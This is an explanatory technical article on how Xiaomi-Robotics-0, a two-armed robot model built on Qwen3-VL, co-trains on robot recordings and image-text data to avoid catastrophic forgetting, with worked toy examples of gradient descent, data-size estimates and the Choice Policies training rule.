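# Xiaomi-Robotics-0: mixing image-text data into robot training to prevent forgetting

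## Why can a robot model forget what its language model knew?

Xiaomi-Robotics-0 is an open-weight AI model with 4.7 billion parameters that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements for a two-armed robot. The Chinese electronics company Xiaomi released it on February 12, 2026, according to Gasgoo's *Xiaomi Robotics Open-Sources VLA Model Xiaomi-Robotics-0*. Xiaomi built it on Qwen3-VL-4B-Instruct, an existing Alibaba model that answers questions about images.

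Training on recordings of robots teaches the network to move an arm, but it can also destroy the network's ability to answer questions about what the camera sees. Researchers call such a severe loss of earlier abilities catastrophic forgetting. The technical report *Xiaomi-Robotics-0* (Cai, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes an attempt to prevent it by mixing about 200 million timesteps of robot data with more than 80 million samples of images paired with text. After this training, the model kept most of its original test scores.

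Xiaomi published the model's trained weights from before and after its adaptation to particular tasks, with the code for running them. On April 27, Xiaomi (2026) added the adaptation code to its project page. Xiaomi (2026) trained a successor, Xiaomi-Robotics-1, on more than 100,000 hours of real-world data. The company made it open source on August 5, according to TechNode's *Xiaomi open-sources embodied-AI foundation model Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026).

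### A red brick and a red bin

Xiaomi tested its real robots on two tasks, one of which was taking apart Lego structures and sorting the bricks into bins by colour. In a simplified version of this task, a red brick and a blue brick lie on a table, and someone tells the robot to put the red brick in the red bin.

A vision-language model (VLM) takes images and text as input and produces text, so it has no output that could move a robot arm. If it is given a photograph of the table and asked where the red brick is, it writes something like "on the left, beside the blue one". It learned the meanings of "red", "brick" and "left" from a huge collection of images and text.

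A vision-language-action model (VLA) turns the same photograph and an instruction into movements. Engineers usually build one from a VLM because robot recordings are too scarce to train such a model from scratch, as Huang, Zhang and colleagues point out in *MAPS* (2025). The VLM serves as the VLA's backbone, which processes the images and the instruction. A separate network, the action head, turns the backbone's internal results into movements. In Xiaomi-Robotics-0, the backbone is Qwen3-VL-4B-Instruct and the head is a 16-layer diffusion transformer, a network that starts from random numbers and refines them into a movement.

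To collect training data, a person steers the robot's arms by remote control while a computer records. One whole attempt, from the first reach to the brick dropping into the bin, makes one trajectory. Each recorded instant within it is a timestep, with its camera images, the state of the robot's joints and the action at that moment. Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *ChatVLA*, write a trajectory as

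τ = {((v₁, t₁), a₁), ((v₂, t₂), a₂), …, ((v_T, t_T), a_T)}

where v is the image, t the text of the instruction, a the action, and T the number of timesteps. At 30 timesteps a second, the rate at which Xiaomi's model receives its inputs, an attempt lasting twenty seconds makes one trajectory and 600 timesteps. The difference matters when reading the size of Xiaomi's robot data, since the figure of 200 million counts timesteps.

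A VLA of this kind predicts a short sequence of future actions, called an action chunk, all at once. On Xiaomi's real robots, a chunk has 30 steps and covers one second, about enough to lower the gripper the last few centimetres and close it on the brick. The robot carries out some of the chunk, takes new pictures and gets the next chunk. The general definition of a VLA in *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2026) allows each chunk to depend on a history of observations as well as the instruction, but Xiaomi's backbone receives images only from the current timestep.

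Zhou and colleagues describe answering questions about images as modelling π(t | v), the probability of a text given an image, and controlling a robot as modelling π(a | v, t), the probability of an action given an image and an instruction. The same backbone receives the picture of the red brick in both cases. The problem arises because only the desired output differs.

### How robot training damages text

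A network's behaviour depends on its weights, which are billions of adjustable numbers. Training changes them to reduce the loss, a number that measures how far the network's output is from the correct one. For each batch of examples, the training program calculates a small change to each weight that would lower the loss, then makes those changes. This procedure is called gradient descent.

At one timestep, the gripper is just above the red brick. The person in the recording moved the gripper straight down, but the half-trained model predicts a movement down and to the left. The loss measures the gap between the two movements, and the program adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it. Some of those weights also help produce the word "red" when someone asks what colour the brick is. An adjustment that improves the grasp may spoil that answer, and the loss won't reflect the damage because the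 training included no questions about colour. The program repeats this process many thousands of times, so even small adjustments can add up and move the weights far from the values that produced sensible text.

On this account, a model can forget even when the two abilities don't conflict, because they share weights and the loss covers only one of them. Huang and colleagues note that ordinary fine-tuning minimises the loss on the new task without limiting how far the weights drift from their earlier values. This explanation is much older than robot models. *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* (2016) attributes forgetting to training on tasks in sequence, where the second task changes weights that were important for the first. It also describes a remedy, which is to interleave the data of both tasks so that training fits the weights to both.

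Robot data probably makes the problem worse than most second tasks would. In *Actions as Language*, Hancock, Wu and colleagues (2025) attribute the forgetting to a mismatch between the web data a VLM was trained on and the robot data that follows. They measured how probable Gemma-3-12B-IT, a Google VLM, rated the same robot actions in two formats before any robot training. Actions in ordinary words were far more probable than actions in rarely used tokens (the units of text a model works with), which many VLAs use. A model's weights have to change more when the new targets are further from what it already produces.

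A separate action head avoids the odd tokens, but its weights start out random. If the backbone trains along with it, the early corrections the head passes back partly reflect that randomness, which Hancock and colleagues list as a way to corrupt what the VLM had learned. Robot recordings also lack variety. If the brick to pick up is red in every recording, a network can do well without attending to the word "red", and Huang and colleagues count such accidental correlations among the causes of forgetting.

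Robot training can make a model lose almost all of its ability to understand images. A version of Cai and colleagues' model trained without image-text data scored zero on all ten of their image-understanding tests, and *TwinBrainVLA* (2026) reports that the same backbone's score on one such test fell from 88.87% to 0.04% after robot-only training.

### An illustration with two weights

A network with only two weights, w₁ and w₂, can show both how robot training causes forgetting and how mixing in image-text data prevents it. Its image-text loss is (w₁ − 1)², so it answers questions perfectly when w₁ is 1, whatever w₂ is. Its robot loss is (w₁ + w₂ − 3)², so it moves the arm perfectly when the two weights add up to 3. Training starts at (1, 0), which represents the VLM before any training on robot data. At that point the image-text loss is 0 and the robot loss is 4.

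Training now continues on robot data alone. The slope of the robot loss is the same for both weights, 2(w₁ + w₂ − 3), which is −4 at the start. Gradient descent moves each weight against its slope, so both rise by equal amounts. With a step size of 0.1, the first step leads to (1.4, 0.4). The robot loss falls from 4 to 1.44, while the image-text loss rises from 0 to 0.16. Both weights keep rising equally until they add up to 3, at (2, 1), where the robot loss is zero and the image-text loss is 1.

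The network could have learned the robot task without this damage. Every point on the line w₁ + w₂ = 3 solves the task, including (1, 2), which leaves the first weight unchanged. The robot loss is the same at every point on the line, and gradient descent reached (2, 1) because it is the point nearest the start.

Training on both losses together favours weights that preserve the old ability, which the robot loss alone does not. The first step is the same as before because the image-text loss and its slope are both zero at the start. The two runs diverge from (1.4, 0.4) onwards, as the image-text loss pulls w₁ back towards 1 and w₂ has to change more to reduce the robot loss. With the same step size, w₁ rises to about 1.61 on the third step, then falls. The old ability therefore gets worse before it recovers, and the weights end at (1, 2), where both losses are zero.

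| Training | Final weights (w₁, w₂) | Image-text loss | Robot loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 0) | 0 | 4 |
| Robot only | (2, 1) | 1 | 0 |
| Robot only, then image-text only | (1, 1) | 0 | 1 |
| Both together | (1, 2) | 0 | 0 |

The third row shows why the two kinds of data should be mixed in the same training run. Image-text training after robot training restores the first ability by pulling w₁ back to 1, but this makes the robot skill worse because it had come to rely on w₁ = 2.

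The illustration is simpler than reality because one setting of the weights serves both tasks. *Elastic Weight Consolidation (EWC)* (2021) pictures the acceptable settings for each task as an ellipse, with the settings that serve every task where the ellipses overlap, and notes that the overlap is an assumption. If the robot loss were (w₁ − 2)² instead, the two tasks would need different values of w₁, and no mixture of data could minimize both losses. The mixing ratio would then determine how much each ability suffers. With equal shares, training would settle at w₁ = 1.5, leaving a loss of 0.25 on each task. With three parts robot loss to one part image-text loss, it would settle at 1.75, and most of the remaining loss would be on the image-text task.

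The evidence is mixed on which of the two pictures is closer to a real VLA. Zhou and colleagues trained a VLA on three parts robot data to one part image-text data and tested it on five real-world tasks. It kept more of its question-answering ability than the alternatives did, but its success rate on the robot fell sharply. They concluded that the two skills compete for the same weights. *TwinBrainVLA* found that even a one-to-one mixture did not stop understanding from collapsing in the backbone that Xiaomi used.

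However, *Bring Back Language to Actions* (Aissi, Sigaud and colleagues, 2026) blended the weights of π0.5, a VLA from the company Physical Intelligence, with those of its original VLM, choosing the proportions separately for different parts of the model. The blend scored 48.7 on a standard test of questions about images, against 8.2 for π0.5 and 53.8 for the original VLM. On three sets of simulated robot tasks, it succeeded about as often as π0.5, between 88% and 93% of the time. So for at least one real model and some fairly simple tasks, a single set of weights can handle both image questions and robot control nearly as well as the specialised models do. This result doesn't show whether ordinary training on mixed data finds such weights.

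The illustration makes two further simplifications. First, real networks have limited capacity, and a model with a few billion weights may not have a spare w₂ for every skill a new robot needs. Second, the image-text loss in the illustration represents all of the old ability, but a real collection of captions and questions covers only part of it, so training on that collection protects the abilities its questions exercise and perhaps some related ones.

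### History: web data in RT-2

Co-training, or training on robot data and image-text data in the same run, goes back to RT-2, a robot model from Google DeepMind. In *RT-2*, Brohan, Brown and colleagues (2023) introduced the term "vision-language-action model" and wrote robot actions as text. They divided the range of each component of a movement into 256 steps, so that an action became a short string of whole numbers and one network could produce either an answer or a movement in the same format. Their robot data came from 13 robots that had worked in an office kitchen over 17 months. They mixed this data with the web data behind the original VLM, giving the robot data extra weight in each batch, and called the method co-fine-tuning. At both model sizes they compared, 5 billion and 55 billion parameters, models trained on the mixture handled new objects, backgrounds and surroundings better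 than models trained on robot data alone. Brohan and colleagues attributed this to the model retaining concepts from its earlier training. However, they inferred this from the robot's performance, since the comparison did not test how well the model still answered questions.

### Having an ability, expressing it and using it

Most of the later work has the same gap as the RT-2 experiment. "The model still knows what a red brick is" can mean at least three things. The model has the ability if its internal activity differs reliably between red bricks and blue ones. It can express the ability in text if it writes "red" when asked the brick's color. It uses the ability to act if changing "red" to "blue" in the instruction sends the gripper to the other brick. A model can meet one of these conditions and fail another, so a test of one is weak evidence about the others.

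The zeros that Cai and colleagues measured after training without image-text data suggest that the model had stopped producing anything that counts as an answer. Several of their ten tests consist of yes-or-no or multiple-choice questions, on which blind guessing would earn a fair number of points, so a model that had merely become bad at seeing should have scored about as well as a guesser. Other teams describe much the same behaviour. The robot-only model of Zhou and colleagues gave only unintelligible replies to questions, and a standard VLA on the Qwen3-VL-4B backbone in *LangForce* (2026) could no longer converse coherently even without an image. These results show that the models had lost the ability to give usable answers, but not how much knowledge they still had.

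A model that seems to have forgotten something sometimes still has much of the knowledge. In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) argue that drops in performance often reflect a loss of "task alignment", roughly the link between a model's knowledge and the task, while the knowledge itself remains. They call this spurious forgetting. *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (2026) cites work in which a different prompt, or brief training on a few old examples, restored lost abilities. It concludes that accuracy measured at a single moment cannot distinguish erased knowledge from hidden knowledge.

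Zhou and colleagues think the same happens in robot models. When they added short, formulaic written reasoning to the robot data, scores on general image questions rose from zero to a modest level. Phrases about grasping and placing could hardly have taught the model to read charts or documents from scratch, so it had presumably kept some of its old ability. The results Aissi and colleagues got by blending weights cannot support this argument, because their method mixes the original VLM back in, which would restore the ability even if the VLA had lost it completely.

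There is also evidence that some of the knowledge itself is lost. *Semantic Anchoring for Robotic Action Representations* (2026) tracked the internal activity of π0, an earlier model from Physical Intelligence, during robot-only training. Before this training, activity for similar tasks formed clear clusters. That structure eroded as training went on, and models that kept more of it tended to do better in unfamiliar situations. This is a correlation, but it makes it hard to argue that robot training only removes a model's ability to express what it knows. Both kinds of damage probably occur together, but nobody has measured well how much each contributes.

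The third sense, using an ability to act, can fail even when the first is intact. In *Encoded but Not in Control*, Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested four robot models in simulated scenes with six objects each, changing only the name of the object in the instruction. This is like asking for the blue brick in a scene where the training data had always called for the red one. All the objects were within reach and had appeared in training. Depending on the model, the robots went for the old object in 86.5% to 98.3% of trials and for the requested one in at most 13%. On a real robot, π0.5 completed the task with the old object 74.2% of the time and with the requested one 5.8%.

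The models still responded to language. When Jiang and colleagues replaced the whole instruction with a random sentence, success fell in every set of tasks they tried. They also trained linear probes, simple classifiers that take a model's internal activity as input. The probes identified the newly requested object with high accuracy, so the network had retained that information even though the arm went to the wrong object.

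## What data did Xiaomi mix?

Training on image-text data preserves the abilities needed to answer its questions, so the abilities Xiaomi's mixture could preserve depended on its contents. The technical report *Xiaomi-Robotics-0* describes a collection of robot recordings and a collection of image-text samples. Xiaomi made some of the image-text samples from robot recordings.

### The robot recordings

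The robot recordings come from Xiaomi's own robots and from several open datasets, including DROID and MolmoAct. DROID is a large collection recorded in many real locations with the same type of Franka robot arm. The MolmoAct dataset is much smaller. Five operators spent two months recording 10,689 trajectories of a single arm doing 93 tasks in homes and on tabletops, according to *MolmoAct* (2025). They broke household chores into short pieces, so "clean up the dishes" became putting the bowl in the dishwasher, putting the fork in the sink and covering the pot.

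Xiaomi's operators controlled its robots remotely to record only two tasks, collecting 338 hours of Lego disassembly and 400 hours of towel folding. Xiaomi later tested its real robots on the same two tasks, so those tests can't show how the model performs on a kind of work absent from its general training.

These 738 hours of Xiaomi's own recordings would make about 80 million timesteps, or 40% of the 200 million total, if Xiaomi kept 30 timesteps per second. That rate is a reasonable assumption because the running robot receives its inputs 30 times per second to match the training data. The share would be 20% at 15 timesteps per second, and it would also be lower if Xiaomi discarded some of what it collected.

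Such discarding is common. *MolmoAct2* (2026), which describes a successor to the MolmoAct model, reports that its team filtered DROID before training on it. They kept successful attempts that had at least one usable instruction, cut out stretches in which the robot stood idle, and rewrote the language labels. The filtered dataset has 74,604 trajectories and 17,758,044 frames (timesteps) in total. Xiaomi may have used a different version of DROID, but these figures give an idea of its size.

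| Robot data | Published size | Timesteps |
|---|---|---|
| DROID, as filtered for *MolmoAct2* | 74,604 trajectories | 17.8 million |
| MolmoAct | 10,689 trajectories, 112 timesteps on average | 1.2 million |
| Xiaomi's Lego disassembly | 338 hours | 36.5 million, at 30 a second |
| Xiaomi's towel folding | 400 hours | 43.2 million, at 30 a second |
| Xiaomi's whole robot collection | about 200 million timesteps | about 200 million |

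The first four rows add up to just under 100 million, so other open datasets probably supplied about half of the collection.

On these estimates, two tasks account for more than sixty times as many timesteps in the robot data as MolmoAct's 93 tasks. When an image shows a crumpled towel and two robot arms, a model can predict the next action while barely using the instruction. Huang and colleagues count this kind of accidental correlation among the causes of forgetting. The open datasets and the image-text samples have to provide most of the variety.

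### Why the unit matters

Xiaomi's project page gives the size of the robot data as "200M timesteps of robot trajectories", a phrase that Stuff (2026) quoted in full. On the day of the release, Notebookcheck's *Xiaomi announces its first open source robot model to help robots move* instead described "about 200 million distinct robot movements". Most readers would take this to mean 200 million separate trajectories, or attempts at a task, but the figure counts timesteps. Shortening Xiaomi's phrase can easily lead to this mistake if the writer drops "timesteps".

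The two readings differ by a factor of a hundred or more. DROID's filtered trajectories average 238 timesteps, and MolmoAct's average 112. If Xiaomi's recordings were about that short, 200 million timesteps would make between 0.8 and 1.8 million trajectories. The true number is probably lower, since folding a towel takes longer than putting a fork in a sink. Xiaomi's robots later folded about one towel a minute, and at that pace 400 hours of folding would contain only 24,000 attempts.

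At 30 timesteps a second, 200 million timesteps come to about 1,850 hours, or 77 days of continuous recording. This total is less certain than the one for Xiaomi's own data because open datasets don't all use the same frame rate. Still, 200 million trajectories as short as MolmoAct's would last more than 200,000 hours at the same rate. That is more than twice the 100,000 hours of data, gathered without robots, on which Xiaomi trained the successor model, Xiaomi-Robotics-1. *Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0* (2026), which describes a model for predicting driving and robot scenes, puts the open robot datasets it uses at tens of thousands to millions of trajectories.

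The unit also affects how the robot data compares with the image-text data. Going by the totals, Xiaomi had two and a half times as many timesteps as image-text samples. But two neighbouring timesteps are a thirtieth of a second apart, and their images look almost the same. Their targets do too. If the model has to predict the next 30 actions from each timestep, 29 of the 30 are the same actions shifted by one place. The gripper descending towards the red brick for one second gives the training program 30 examples, and they teach it little more than a handful would. Photographs of a street market and a bar chart have far less in common. The image-text collection is therefore probably the more varied of the two, although it has fewer items. (Xiaomi also chose how often to draw from each collection, at one image-text sample for every six robot samples.)

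### What the image-text samples contain

Cai and colleagues cite four public collections for general image-text data. Conceptual Captions and Conceptual 12M pair pictures from the web with short descriptions based on the text that websites attach to them. Cambrian-1 and FineVision are newer collections for training VLMs, with many questions and answers about images. All four are meant to preserve the model's broad knowledge of what things are and what they are called.

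The remaining samples come from robot recordings, for which the report again cites DROID and MolmoAct. According to the report, Xiaomi wanted the model to better understand images from robot cameras, which are in unusual places, often on the wrist. Xiaomi's less detailed project page, also called *Xiaomi-Robotics-0*, describes all 80 million samples as general vision-language data.

Images from a robot's wrist camera look different from ordinary photographs, which people usually take by standing back, holding the camera level and putting the subject in the frame. As the gripper closes in on a red brick, the brick may fill half the picture while the metal fingers hide much of the rest. If the wrist turns 180 degrees, a blue brick that was on the left of the image appears on the right, though neither brick has moved. A model that learned "left" and "brick" from web photographs can easily misread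 such images. Xiaomi's robot has two wrist cameras and only one external camera, so most of its images are of this kind.

DROID and MolmoAct are of limited help because both feature single arms, whereas Xiaomi's robot has two. The report's comparison also removes all image-text data at once, rather than only the robot-derived samples, so it doesn't show how much those samples contributed.

Both sources feed into four kinds of task. In **visual grounding**, the model finds something in an image. Given a picture of the table and the words "the red brick", it might output the pixel coordinates of two opposite corners of a box around the brick, such as (212, 340) and (268, 391). This is perhaps the ordinary image task closest to robot control, since a robot has to locate the brick before it can pick it up.

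**Visual question answering** pairs questions about an image with short answers. A question can be about a robot's workspace, such as how many bricks are on the table ("two") or what colour the brick nearest the gripper is. Other questions can be about a bar chart or a street sign, which have little to do with robots, but answering them uses abilities that robot training alone would not.

In **captioning**, the model describes the whole image, for instance "A robot gripper hovers over a red brick, with a blue brick to the right and two plastic bins behind them." The model has to choose what to mention and put it into a sentence. If robot training has damaged its ability to write, the damage will show up sooner in a caption than in a one-word answer.

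The fourth kind, **embodied reasoning and planning**, concerns what a robot could do in the scene. Cai and colleagues divide it into three parts. The first is questions about the robot's situation, such as whether the gripper is close enough to grasp the red brick. The second is high-level plans, such as to pull the top brick off a Lego structure, carry it to the red bin and return for the next one. The third is point trajectory prediction, in which the model writes a path through the image as a series of points, such as (240, 120), (240, 210), (238, 330) for a gripper coming down on the brick.

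A point path is nearly an action, but the model produces it as text, so these samples link the two halves of the training. DROID and MolmoAct appear in both halves, so the same picture can be paired with a movement as the correct output in one half and a sentence in the other. When the model moves the arm, it may still not use what it can put into words, as Jiang and colleagues found with other models.

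### How machines wrote the labels

Xiaomi relied heavily on other AI models to label its 80 million samples, which were too many to label by hand. For visual grounding, it combined three tools. Grounding DINO 1.5 and LLMDet are detectors that look for any object described in words, not just objects on a fixed list. Grounded SAM combines a similar detector with a model that traces the object's outline pixel by pixel. Cai and colleagues write that the tools check one another through a "cross-validated consensus mechanism", but don't give the rule for deciding when the tools agree.

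A common way to measure agreement between two boxes is to divide the area they share by the area they cover together:

IoU(A, B) = area(A ∩ B) / area(A ∪ B)

IoU stands for "intersection over union". If two tools each draw a 100-by-100-pixel box around the red brick, one 10 pixels to the right of the other, the boxes share 9,000 pixels and together cover 11,000, for a score of 0.82. If the third tool marks the blue brick instead, its score with either of the others is zero. A rule that requires two of the three tools to agree would keep the red brick's location, while a rule that requires all three would discard the sample. Stricter rules give cleaner labels, but they also remove images that detectors find hard, such as one of a brick half hidden behind a gripper finger. The model is supposed to learn from such images in the robot-derived data.

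Cross-checking helps more if the tools make different mistakes. If each picked the wrong object 10% of the time, independently of the others, at least two would be wrong in only 2.8% of cases (3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³). If they always failed on the same images, the rate would stay at 10%. The real figure is probably in between. Grounded SAM normally uses an earlier version of Grounding DINO to find the object, and many of the same researchers built Grounded SAM and Grounding DINO 1.5, so the votes of these two tools are not very independent.

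For question answering and captions, Xiaomi used existing VLMs to rewrite the labels and improve their quality. The report cites Qwen3-VL for this step but doesn't give the model's size. Xiaomi's backbone, Qwen3-VL-4B-Instruct, belongs to the same family, so it was trained partly on labels written by a related model, or possibly by the same model.

Using labels from the backbone's own family may help prevent forgetting. These labels are close to what the backbone would have written anyway, so training on them mostly holds the weights in place while the robot data pushes them elsewhere. This is similar to the illustration with two weights, where the image-text loss started at zero because the original model already answered perfectly. Captions in an unfamiliar style would have moved the weights in yet another direction.

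The disadvantage is that the loss then measures agreement with Qwen3-VL rather than correctness. If the labelling model mistakes a dark red brick for a brown one, the sample trains the backbone to call it brown. A larger labelling model might correct some of the backbone's errors, but models from the same family are likely to share others. Public tests offer some protection when their answers come from another source, because a mistake shared with Qwen3-VL then lowers the model's score.

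Xiaomi also used VLMs to generate the questions, plans and point paths from robot recordings. Here the VLM can make another kind of error by describing what would usually happen instead of what did. If the operator dropped the brick and picked it up again, a generated plan might leave out the drop. The later images in the recording could reveal this error, but the report doesn't describe checking for it. The report also gives no error rate for any of the machine-made labels, so it is hard to tell how common such errors are.

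### Possible overlap with the tests

Xiaomi used ten public tests to measure how much the model had retained, and some of the image-text data may closely resemble them. Four of the tests have their own training questions: ChartQA (charts), ScienceQA (school science), AI2D (scientific diagrams) and TextVQA (writing in photographs). Large collections for training VLMs often include such questions, so Cambrian-1 and FineVision are the obvious places to check for them.

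Cai and colleagues cite both collections as a whole and don't list the parts they used. They also don't mention searching the 80 million samples for test questions. It is therefore unclear whether Xiaomi's mixture included the training sets of these four tests, and there is no evidence that it included the test questions.

A model trained on ChartQA's training questions has practised reading similar charts and answering in the expected format. This is legitimate, but it makes the test a poor guide to abilities the mixture didn't cover. If the mixture accidentally included test questions, the model could have memorised the answers. Either kind of overlap would complicate the comparison with the original backbone, because a high score might reflect new practice as well as preserved ability.

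### What Xiaomi has released

Outsiders can't easily settle such questions, because Xiaomi has shared more of the model than of its data. Besides the general weights and the code, Xiaomi offers versions adapted to three sets of simulated robot tasks (LIBERO, CALVIN and SimplerEnv) on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. Neither the report nor the project page announces a release of the 738 hours of Lego and towel recordings or of the finished image-text collection.

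The main public datasets are available from their original makers, so another team could assemble a similar mix. It would have to guess which parts Xiaomi kept and how strictly the three detectors had to agree, and generate its own captions, plans and point paths. If its model forgot more or less than Xiaomi's did, the team would have trouble telling whether the method or the data was responsible.

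## How did the two steps of training work?

Xiaomi mixed image-text data with robot data only in the first of two training steps. In step one, the backbone learned to predict movements while continuing to train on question answering, captioning and planning. In step two, Xiaomi froze the backbone, so its weights could no longer change, and trained the action head on robot data alone. The two steps make up pre-training, the general training done before the model is adapted to a particular robot.

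Two simpler recipes have known problems. One is to freeze the VLM from the start and train only a new action head. This cannot cause forgetting, but when Driess, Springenberg and colleagues (2025) tried it in *Knowledge Insulating Vision-Language-Action Models*, the robot's performance was 0%. They explain that the VLM had never trained on robot data, so its internal results lacked what a robot needs. The other recipe is to train the VLM and the new head together. They report that π0, trained this way, grasped a piece of trash when told to put a spoon in a bin. They suspect that corrections from the head, whose weights started out random, had damaged the VLM's ability to follow instructions.

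Xiaomi's training order avoids both problems. The backbone gets its robot training before it is frozen, and the new head sends no corrections into it during pre-training. Driess and colleagues used an older VLM, PaliGemma, so a frozen Qwen3-VL might have done better than 0%, but Xiaomi doesn't report trying it.

### A large backbone and a small head

The backbone and the action head are both transformers, networks that process a sequence of tokens layer by layer. They have separate weights, but the head can use the backbone's intermediate results, an arrangement called a mixture of transformers.

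Most of the 4.7 billion parameters are in the backbone. Xiaomi lists 36 layers and 4.4 billion parameters for the backbone of a version of the successor model, which appears to use the same one. That would leave about 0.3 billion for the 16-layer head of Xiaomi-Robotics-0. The estimate is consistent with the successor's head, which has 604 million parameters in 36 layers, or about 268 million for every 16.

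The robot's computer runs the large backbone once and the small head five times to produce one action chunk. This takes 80 milliseconds in total on an RTX 4090, a consumer graphics card.

### Image-text samples in step one

On image-text samples, the backbone trains by next-token prediction, the usual method for language models. It receives the image, the question and the correct answer up to some point, and outputs a probability for every token that could come next. The loss depends on the probability it gave to the right one:

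L_text = −Σⱼ log p(yⱼ | image, question, y₁, …, yⱼ₋₁)

Here yⱼ is the j-th token of the correct answer, p is the probability the model gave it, and the sum runs over the whole answer.

Suppose the question is "What colour is the brick?" and the correct answer is "red". If the model gives "red" a probability of 0.9, that token adds 0.11 to the loss. If robot training has lowered the probability to 0.01, the token adds 4.6, and the correction is much stronger. An image-text sample therefore has the most effect when the ability it tests has started to weaken.

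### Why averaging two valid movements can fail

Robot samples need a different kind of output, because a movement is a set of continuous numbers. The simplest choice is to have the model predict one movement and penalise its distance from the demonstrated one. This works badly when people demonstrate the same task in different ways.

If a Lego tower stands between the gripper and the red brick, the operator might steer around it to the left in half of the recordings, written as −1, and to the right in the other half, written as +1. A model that has to give a single answer minimizes its squared error by predicting 0, which drives the gripper straight into the tower. The average squared error is then 1. Always going left or always going right would give an average of 2, because the squared error is 0 half the time and 4 the other half.

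Xiaomi instead measures distance with the L1 error, which adds up the absolute differences. This removes the preference for the middle, but every prediction from −1 to +1 has the same average error of 1, so the loss still doesn't steer the model away from the tower.

### Choice Policies

Xiaomi's solution comes from *Coordinated Humanoid Manipulation with Choice Policies* (Qi, Wang and colleagues, 2025). The model outputs several candidate action chunks at once, and the training program corrects only the one closest to the demonstration. The model can then output going left and going right as separate candidates.

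In Xiaomi-Robotics-0, the backbone receives each robot sample as this sequence:

images, instruction, robot state, A₁, A₂, …, A_T, S

A small network converts the robot's state, such as its joint positions, into a token. A₁ to A_T are action tokens, one for each of the T steps in the chunk, and S is the score token. The action and score tokens contain no information about the scene at first. The backbone uses their positions to gather relevant information from the images, instruction and state earlier in the sequence.

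The model uses each action token to produce N predictions of the action at that step. The first predictions from all T tokens form the first candidate chunk, the second predictions form the second, and so on. The model also produces N numbers from the score token, one for each candidate. It does all of this in a single pass through the backbone. Cai and colleagues don't give the value of N, while Qi and colleagues used five candidates.

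The term "score" is slightly misleading because each score is a prediction of a candidate's error, so a lower one is better. Cai and colleagues describe the training rule in words, and Xiaomi writes it out for the successor:

eₖ = ‖âₖ − a‖₁

L_robot = minₖ eₖ + Σₖ (ŝₖ − eₖ)²

In these formulas, a is the demonstrated chunk, âₖ is the k-th candidate, eₖ is its L1 error and ŝₖ is its predicted score. The first term of the loss contains only the smallest error, which is why people call the rule "winner takes all". The second term trains every score. Qi and colleagues use squared error where Xiaomi uses L1, but the rule is otherwise the same. Their code treats the errors as fixed numbers when training the scores, so the score loss can't change a candidate to make its error match the prediction.

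A chunk with only two numbers can illustrate the rule. The demonstration is (0.2, 0.4), and the model generates three candidates.

| Candidate | L1 error | Corrected towards the demonstration? | Target for its score |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.1, 0.3) | 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2 | Yes | 0.2 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.4 | No | 0.4 |
| (−0.2, −0.4) | 0.4 + 0.8 = 1.2 | No | 1.2 |

The third candidate goes in nearly the opposite direction, and the rule doesn't change it. This is useful if that direction leads around the other side of the tower. When a later recording shows (−0.2, −0.5), the third candidate has the smallest error, 0.1 compared with 1.1 for the first, so the rule selects it. Ordinary training would have pulled all three candidates towards both demonstrations and left them somewhere in between.

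Correcting the winning candidate also shifts the losing ones a little, because they all depend on the same backbone. A candidate that starts far from every demonstration may never win, in which case it gets no direct correction.

Qi and colleagues tested the method on a humanoid robot that picked up a plate, passed it from one hand to the other and put it in a dishwasher rack. They trained it on 100 demonstrations. The robot inserted the plate in 7 of 10 attempts when it used the candidate with the best score, 3 when it chose a candidate at random, and none when it averaged all five.

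This fits the argument about averages, but it doesn't isolate the effect of averaging, because the candidates had partly specialised in different phases of the task. One took over for reaching and handing over and another for grasping, so an average of all five also included movements meant for other phases. A standard network with a single prediction managed 5 insertions, and a difference of two in ten attempts could easily be chance.

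The robot results of Choice Policies matter less for Xiaomi, because the finished model doesn't use these candidates. In step two, Xiaomi removes the state, action and score tokens from the backbone's input, and the action head produces the movements. Xiaomi trains the backbone to predict candidates so that it learns to represent what matters for movement, such as where the brick is relative to the gripper.

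Removing the added tokens doesn't change how the backbone processes the images and the instruction, because those tokens come last and each token in a language model like Qwen3-VL depends only on the ones before it. With the successor, Xiaomi found that the head performed worse when it had access to the action tokens. Xiaomi suspects that the head copied the backbone's proposed movements instead of using the scene.

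Step one still has one weakness of training a new head together with the backbone. The parts that turn action tokens into movements start out random, and their corrections go straight into the backbone. The image-text samples are the only safeguard that Cai and colleagues describe for this step.

### One image-text sample for every six robot samples

In step one, Xiaomi drew one image-text sample for every six robot samples, so image-text data made up about 14% of the training. If Xiaomi had drawn from the collections in proportion to their sizes, the share would have been about twice as large, at 29%.

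Cai and colleagues report 40,000 pre-training updates, each on a batch of 32,768 samples, for a total of 1.31 billion samples. They don't say how they divided the updates between the two steps, so the amount of image-text training is uncertain. The table shows what that amount would be if step one took all or half of the updates.

| | Image-text data | Robot data |
|---|---|---|
| Size of collection | 80 million samples | 200 million timesteps |
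| Average number in a batch | 4,681 | 28,087 |
| Draws, if step one had all 40,000 updates | 187 million | 1.12 billion |
| Passes through the collection | 2.3 | 5.6 |
| Draws, if step one had 20,000 updates | 94 million | 562 million |
| Passes through the collection | 1.2 | 2.8 |

The figure of 2.3 passes is probably an upper estimate, because step two must have taken some of the 40,000 updates unless that number covers only one step. The model trained on a typical picture of a street sign or bar chart only once or twice. It got far more samples from each robot scene. At 30 timesteps a second and 5.6 passes, one second of towel folding provides 168 samples.

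Large batches help the mixture prevent forgetting. If Xiaomi mixed the two kinds of data within each batch, every update used several thousand image-text samples alongside the robot data. With a batch of seven, each update would have used only one image-text sample, and the protection against forgetting would have varied widely from one update to the next.

In the earlier illustration, if one setting of the weights serves both tasks, the ratio affects only the speed of training. If the best w₁ is 1 for image questions and 2 for robot control, training with six parts robot loss to one part image-text loss would settle at w₁ = 1.86, where the robot loss is only 0.02 but the image-text loss is 0.73. This ratio therefore protects the old abilities well only if the conflict between the tasks is mild.

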